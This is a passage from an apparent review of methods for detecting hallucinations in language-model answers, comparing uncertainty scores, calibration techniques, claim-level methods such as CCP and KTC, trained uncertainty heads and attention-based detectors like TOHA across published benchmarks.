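The rankings of the methods barely carried over from one task to another. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With the model fixed, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. A method that beats another on one task thus has about a 55% chance of beating it on another task, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 for LongWiki and 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for NonExistentRefusal.

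This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone choosing a method from a published table. Some of it arises because the criteria differ more than the tasks in most benchmarks do, but a user's own criterion may differ just as much.

RAGTruth was the hardest task for most methods. With Llama 2 13B, answer length alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. One bad passage is enough to make an answer count as a hallucination, and a longer answer has more places for one. The share of bad answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, MSP was near or below chance with the two Llama models, but with Mistral its ROC-AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth.

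Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which the team designed for checking single claims, and the MSP version of CoCoA best balanced average accuracy and stability across the twelve combinations of task and model. Plain MSP had a similar or higher average but varied more. Rankings were more consistent at the bottom, where the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst methods in ten of the twelve combinations. Changing the language-model judge had little effect on the comparisons, which answers part of Ielanskyi and colleagues' objection.

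### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Agnimo and colleagues used only models from 2023 because RAGTruth's human annotations apply to specific answers from those models. The MBZUAI group has since used LM-Polygraph on somewhat newer models. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3 70B and three smaller open models.

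On questions with a single correct answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855, far above MSP's 0.495 on the same model. The PRR of stated confidence was 0.764 for Llama-3.3 70B and about 0.43 for the two smallest models. These results fit the team's suspicion about model size and weaken the case against asking a model how confident it is. But the GPT-4.1 result is based on only 28 wrong answers out of 539.

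Goloburda and colleagues then rewrote the same questions in two ways. In one version, each question had several correct answers, for example "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". A model may give each faction a probability of 0.5, so its MSP uncertainty is 0.5 even though either answer is correct. Repeated samples also differ, which raises the scores of DegMat and similar methods. In the other version, the researchers removed information needed to answer the question. The correct response was to request clarification, but the models did this at most 3.5% of the time and usually gave an answer with low uncertainty.

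Averaged over the five models, MSP's PRR fell from 0.58 on single-answer questions to 0.42 on questions with several answers, and to 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions. The PRR of stated confidence fell furthest on questions with several answers, from 0.61 to 0.26, and with Llama-3.3 70B it was close to useless at 0.08. So the strong result for stated confidence may not hold for the kinds of questions that real users ask.

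Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scoring such reasoning is difficult. In that study, Qwen3-80B carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, writing out its reasoning and then choosing an action at each step. A GPT-5.2 judge labelled 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. Scores from token probabilities had a PRR of 0.40 to 0.42 when computed on the chosen action, but only 0.17 to 0.28 when computed on the reasoning. This is consistent with the length results in the team's benchmark, since the reasoning is longer than the action.

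*GUT* (2026) compares a new method with 45 existing ones on four models, including the small Qwen3-4B, and reports that the new method leads by an average of about 12% in PRR. Developers usually find that their own method wins, so this result needs independent testing. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### From a score to a confidence figure

Even when scores rank answers well, a value like −6.858 is hard for a user to interpret. To convert scores into confidence figures between 0 and 1, a developer needs a calibration set of held-out answers whose uncertainty and quality are known. The simplest methods use only the uncertainties. Quantile scaling, for example, gives an answer a confidence of 0.5 if half of the calibration answers were more uncertain. But if the model gets 95% of such questions right, 0.5 is misleadingly low for a typical answer.

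Vashurin and colleagues therefore propose performance-calibrated confidence, which estimates the quality of an answer from calibration answers with similar uncertainty. The binned version sorts the calibration answers into ranges of uncertainty and reports the average quality in each range. This can change the ranking of answers, because a more uncertain range may by chance have a higher average quality than a less uncertain one.

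The isotonic version prevents this by fitting a curve that can only go down as uncertainty goes up. Suppose four groups of 100 calibration answers have these averages:

| Uncertainty | Average quality | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 (merged, at 0.25) |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 (merged, at 0.25) |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Quality rises between the second and third groups, so the procedure merges them into one point with their average quality, 0.75, and an uncertainty halfway between theirs. It then joins the points with straight lines. A new answer with an uncertainty of 0.325 lies halfway between the merged point and the last one, so its confidence is 0.575.

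Both versions matched actual quality better than the simple scaling methods did for almost every uncertainty score in the benchmark. The isotonic version changed PRR by 0.001 or less for nearly all the scores. The binned version changed some PRRs considerably and raised P(True)'s by 0.78. P(True) had ranked the pooled answers largely backwards, and the binned version could reverse that order, which the isotonic version cannot do because its curve only goes down.

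Calibration therefore can't fix a poor score. If uncertainty is unrelated to quality, the isotonic curve is almost flat, and every answer gets a confidence near the model's average quality, say 0.7. That figure is accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. Its meaning also depends on the quality measure used to fit the curve. If that measure is AlignScore, a confidence of 0.7 is a predicted AlignScore, which is not quite the same as a 70% chance that the answer is true.

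The larger risk is that the new task differs from the calibration data. Vashurin and colleagues fitted their curves on the combined training examples from all the datasets and tested them on test examples from the same datasets, so their results show how well calibration works when the task matches the calibration data. A curve fitted only to the translations, which had an average AlignScore of about 0.85, would give far too much confidence to the summaries, which averaged below 0.1. The order of the summaries would stay the same, so a reviewer could still start with the most uncertain, but a rule such as "show answers above 0.8" would let through many bad ones. Agnimo and colleagues cite Bakman and others (2025), who tested nineteen methods and found most sensitive to the choice of threshold.

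Applying a threshold can even change the data itself. In Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, a decision passes from a small model to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using runs of the small model alone. Once the larger model takes some of the steps, the small model receives different inputs and its uncertainty scores shift, so the number of handovers differs from the number planned, though only slightly in their experiments. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial run with handovers switched on until the number of handovers is right.

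## Flagging false claims inside an answer

A long answer contains many statements, and a single score for all of them can't show which one is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Madonna in which the model stated her date and place of birth correctly but got the number of her Grammy Awards wrong. The reader needs that number flagged, because withholding the whole biography would also remove a lot of correct text.

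Their procedure for placing the mark has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "Madonna was born in Bay City, Michigan". The team used GPT-4 for this.
2. A program matches the words of each claim to the tokens of the original answer, which gives it the probabilities behind each word.
3. It computes a score for each word and combines these into one uncertainty score for the claim.
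4. It compares this score with a threshold that the developer has set on validation data, meaning other claims whose truth is known.
5. It highlights the words of every claim above the threshold, except words that also belong to a claim below it.

Step 2 failed for about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. These claims had no match in the answer because the splitting model had declined to respond or had used different words. The team left them out of its tests, but in real use they would go unchecked. DegMat and other methods that compare several answers don't fit the procedure, since a second biography may not mention the Grammys.

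### Three kinds of doubt

MSP needs little change to score a claim. A program multiplies the probabilities of the claim's own tokens and ignores the rest. But a word can have a low probability for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose a model has written "He graduated in" and continues with "painting". These were its options:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "painting" |
|---|---|---|
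| painting | 0.4 | the chosen word |
| art | 0.1 | agrees |
| sculpture | 0.2 | contradicts |
| acting | 0.1 | contradicts |
| 1951 | 0.2 | neutral |

The 0.2 on "1951" reflects uncertainty about which claim to make, since the sentence could have given the year he graduated instead of the subject he studied. The 0.1 on "art" reflects uncertainty about wording. The 0.3 on "sculpture" and "acting" reflects uncertainty about the claim's value, here what he studied, and only this kind suggests a factual error.

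The team's method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), removes the first two kinds. For each word, a program takes the ten most probable options, puts each one in place of the chosen word, and uses an NLI model to compare the new text with the original. It then computes

$$\text{CCP}_{\text{word}}=\frac{\text{probability of options that entail the original}}{\text{probability of options that entail or contradict it}}$$

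For "painting", this is

$$\frac{0.4+0.1}{0.4+0.1+0.2+0.1}=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625$$

MSP would use 0.4 for the same word. The year drops out of the calculation because it is neutral. Function words such as "in" always get a CCP of 1, and the uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product over its words:

$$U_{\text{CCP}}(\text{claim})=1-\prod_{j}\text{CCP}_{\text{word}}(x_j)$$

If the claim has one other content word, with a CCP of 0.9, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.625 × 0.9, or about 0.44.

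The result depends heavily on the NLI labels. Strictly speaking, graduating in art does not entail graduating in painting, and if the NLI model labelled that pair neutral, the word's CCP would be 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Missing a contradiction distorts the score more. If the model labelled "sculpture" and "acting" neutral as well, CCP would be 1 and would no longer reflect any doubt about the subject. An NLI model with 22 million parameters worked as well as the default with 350 million. The amount of context mattered more than model size. Comparing whole sentences up to the word, instead of only the claim's own words, lowered ROC-AUC by over 0.07.

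### Results on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 people whom GPT-4 listed as the most famous since 1900. For the larger English tests, they labelled the claims with FactScore, a tool that uses ChatGPT and a copy of Wikipedia to check whether a claim is supported. CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 with Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, 0.71 with Jais 13B and 0.58 with GPT-3.5-turbo. These scores were 0.04 to 0.07 above the next-best score for each model. All the methods performed worse later in the biographies, perhaps because models tend to begin with well-known facts.

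People checked 100 claims by Vicuna 13B against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both annotators said so. CCP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on these claims, compared with 0.72 for FactScore and at most 0.69 for the other uncertainty scores. Based on this result, the team calls uncertainty scores a strong alternative to tools that consult an external source.

A test on 100 claims is too small to establish that CCP is better than FactScore. At the error rates in these data, at most about 30 of the claims were bad, so CCP's 0.06 lead in ROC-AUC could easily be chance. FactScore was also at a disadvantage because it only gives a yes-or-no verdict. ROC-AUC counts a tie between a bad claim and a good one as half a success, and a tool with two possible outputs produces many ties. CCP's lead over the other uncertainty scores is more believable, since it recurs across models and languages.

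CCP did much worse on GPT-4's biographies in Arabic, with a ROC-AUC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The team attributes this to the small number of false claims in GPT-4's text, but a small number makes ROC-AUC noisier without pushing it towards 0.5. OpenAI's interface also returned at most five options per token instead of ten, but in the team's tests, going from ten to five lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.02. Neither explanation fully accounts for why the two commercial models gave the weakest results.

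Vashurin and colleagues later repeated the test on a larger scale, with more than 10,000 claims in four languages. GPT-4 reasoned about each claim before labelling it supported, unsupported or unknown, and the team dropped the unknown ones.

| Language and model | Unsupported claims | CCP, ROC-AUC | Best other score, ROC-AUC | CCP, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
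| English, Jais 13B | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The Russian PR-AUC is the highest in the table, but guessing would already score about 0.59 there. In Chinese, CCP was only slightly better than guessing by this measure and tied with P(True).

The labels were better than FactScore's, at least in English. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 98% of 97 English claims, whereas FactScore agreed on 77% of its 100. In the other three languages, GPT-4's agreement was 89%. In Russian, only 15.6% of the claims in the human-checked sample were false, while 58.6% of those in the benchmark were unsupported. Disagreement on 11% of labels can't explain this gap, so the sample is weak evidence of how good the Russian labels are overall.

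### The cost of CCP and a faster method

CCP adds little to generation time, according to its developers. Generating and scoring 100 biographies took 18.5 seconds with MSP, 19.1 with CCP and the small NLI model, and 20.1 with CCP and the large one, so CCP took 3% to 8% longer. These times exclude splitting the answers into claims, and a user who sends every answer to GPT-4 for that step also pays for a second, much larger model.

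Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, measured a much larger slowdown. In their tests at École polytechnique in France, CCP settings with competitive accuracy added 46% to generation time on a graphics processor and up to 369% without one. The two groups used different hardware, models and texts, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Anyone who plans to run CCP on live answers should time it on their own system first.

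Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) keeps CCP's central idea of measuring doubt between contradictory options, but replaces the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. For each candidate token, KTC looks up the tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. The prices "699" and "499" can fill the same place in a sentence, so they have similar neighbours, and KTC treats them as contradictory. It treats "an" and "the" as compatible because they share few neighbours.

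The method then combines these contradictions with the token probabilities in a matrix and computes the matrix's entropy. The entropy is high only if the model has spread its probability over several options that contradict each other. With one of the recommended settings, ten equally probable tokens score 2.30 if they all contradict one another and about 1.30 if none do, whereas ordinary token entropy would be 2.30 in both cases.

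Dentan and colleagues compared the methods on 9,359 human-labelled claims from 16 models, in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had the best ROC-AUC. KTC came second, but it added only 5.6% overhead and needed no graphics processor. KTC did better when only the most suspicious claims were flagged. Over the first fifth of false claims caught, an average of 78% of KTC's flags were correct, compared with 69% of CCP's. This accuracy may matter more than ROC-AUC for a tool that highlights text, because readers will soon ignore highlights that are often wrong.

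The group tuned KTC's settings on the same claims it used to report results, but KTC's advantage held on 19,884 claims outside the tuning set. The group also built one of the two test sets, *MUCH* (2025), so an independent test would be useful. *MUCH* includes a claim splitter that doesn't need a large language model, which avoids the original procedure's extra call to GPT-4.

### Trained detectors

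CCP and KTC apply a fixed formula to token probabilities. Another approach is to train a detector on examples of true and false claims. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built "uncertainty heads", small add-on networks for a language model with about 10 million parameters each. These are separate from the attention heads inside the model. The language model stays frozen during training, so its answers do not change.

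For each token, the uncertainty head receives the attention weights on the last few tokens, from every attention head in every layer, and the logarithms of the highest token probabilities at that step. A marker shows which tokens belong to the claim being checked. A small transformer, the same kind of network that underlies language models, processes the whole answer. The uncertainty head then averages the transformer's outputs over the claim's tokens, and a final classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is a hallucination.

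The team trained a head for Mistral 7B on biographies alone and tested it on other subjects. These are some of the PR-AUCs:

| Subject | Guessing | CCP | Best other trained detector | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Historical and other events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

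The head more than doubled CCP's result on events, although it was not trained on them. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also outperformed CCP in other languages, scoring 0.44 against 0.31 in German, 0.54 against 0.44 in Chinese and 0.58 against 0.49 in Russian.

The choice of inputs seems to explain much of this. Detectors that use hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, probably because hidden states contain so much information about the subject. Detectors that use attention weights could train for ten passes or more. The strongest signal was in the attention to the token just before the current one, and RAUQ is also based on this attention.

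Training requires labelled claims from the specific model being used, because attention heads differ between models. For the largest set, the team gave the model 3,300 prompts of the form "Write a biography of person X" and had GPT-4o split the answers into claims and label them, at a cost of about $100 per model. Adding training data on other subjects improved the results by at most 0.02. Users of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 models that the team covered can skip this step by downloading trained heads.

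GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so some of the head's lead over CCP may come from learning how GPT-4o labels claims, including its mistakes. CCP could not have learned this. The test subjects are also less varied than they look, because every prompt is a request to write about something famous. Such requests are quite different from a question about a contract or a drug dose.

Some detection methods need attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't provide. Dentan and colleagues left one attention-based method out of their comparison for this reason. Uncertainty heads have the same problem, though they otherwise add only 5% to generation time.

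### Checking an answer against a supplied text

Many companies give the model a document along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An answer is then a hallucination if the document does not support it, and a detector can look at how the answer relates to the document. Researchers at Skoltech have worked on this separately from LM-Polygraph. A method called TOHA came from researchers at Skoltech and the Russian bank Sberbank, according to *Ученые «Сколтеха» и Сбербанка разработали экономичный метод для выявления галлюцинаций языковых моделей* (CNews, 2026), a Russian news report based on information from Skoltech. The researchers include Alexey Zaytsev, an associate professor at Skoltech who runs a joint laboratory with the bank.

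The technical paper, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025), is more than a year older than the news. It lists Zaytsev under the "Applied AI Institute" and doesn't list Skoltech as an affiliation. Its method, TOHA, scores whole answers, so it can warn that an answer contains something unsupported but can't identify which claim.

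TOHA treats the prompt and answer tokens as points in a graph. The distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight between them, so stronger attention means a shorter distance. TOHA finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, and divides that length by the number of answer tokens.

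In a two-token answer, the first token might have an attention weight of 0.9 on a word in the document, and the second might have weights of 0.2 on the document and 0.7 on the first token. The shortest links are then 0.1 and 0.3 long, which gives a score of 0.2. If the first token's weight on the document were only 0.3, the links would be 0.7 and 0.3 long and the score would rise to 0.5. A high score therefore means the answer is only loosely connected to the prompt.

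Only a few attention heads show this pattern reliably. TOHA selects up to ten of them using a small set of labelled answers, and 50 were enough in the experiments. Many of the selected heads normally copy words from earlier in the text. When there is nothing to copy, such a head tends to attend to the first token, which often happened in hallucinated answers.

With Mistral 7B, TOHA had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on SQuAD reading-comprehension questions, 0.89 on conversational questions and 0.76 on long answers to web queries. On summaries it reached only 0.60 and 0.66, and a much simpler score, the highest token entropy in the answer, did as well or better. The main comparison also limited how many extra answers competing methods could sample, to one for SelfCheckGPT and five for semantic entropy. Even with this limit, SelfCheckGPT beat TOHA by 0.91 to 0.84 on conversational questions with Llama-3.1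 8B. TOHA's stronger advantage is speed, since it ran about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT with one extra answer. The paper does not compare TOHA with CCP or RAUQ.

PsiloQA is a dataset that marks the exact words that are wrong in models' answers. Its paper, *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), lists Skoltech as the first affiliation and includes Panchenko and Vazhentsev of the LM-Polygraph team as co-authors. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked every part of their answers that conflicted with the passage or the reference answer. The dataset has about 64,000 training examples and 2,897 test examples, and labelling cost around $535. On 100 English examples, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the pooled marks of three human annotators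 by 71%, while the annotators overlapped with one another by 77%.

Uncertainty scores did poorly at this finer level. In English, CCP had an average precision (a form of PR-AUC) of 0.63, and Focus, which adjusts each token's uncertainty using attention weights, had 0.64. A multilingual text classifier with 307 million parameters, which the team trained on PsiloQA, reached 0.85. Unlike the uncertainty methods, the classifier could compare the answer with the Wikipedia passage, so its lead mainly shows how much a reliable source text helps a detector trained to use it.

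The overlap figures look even worse for the uncertainty scores. MSP, CCP and Focus all overlapped with the correct marks by 45.69% in English, and they also tied in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. These ties are unlikely to be a coincidence. The best threshold for each score probably highlighted the entire answer.
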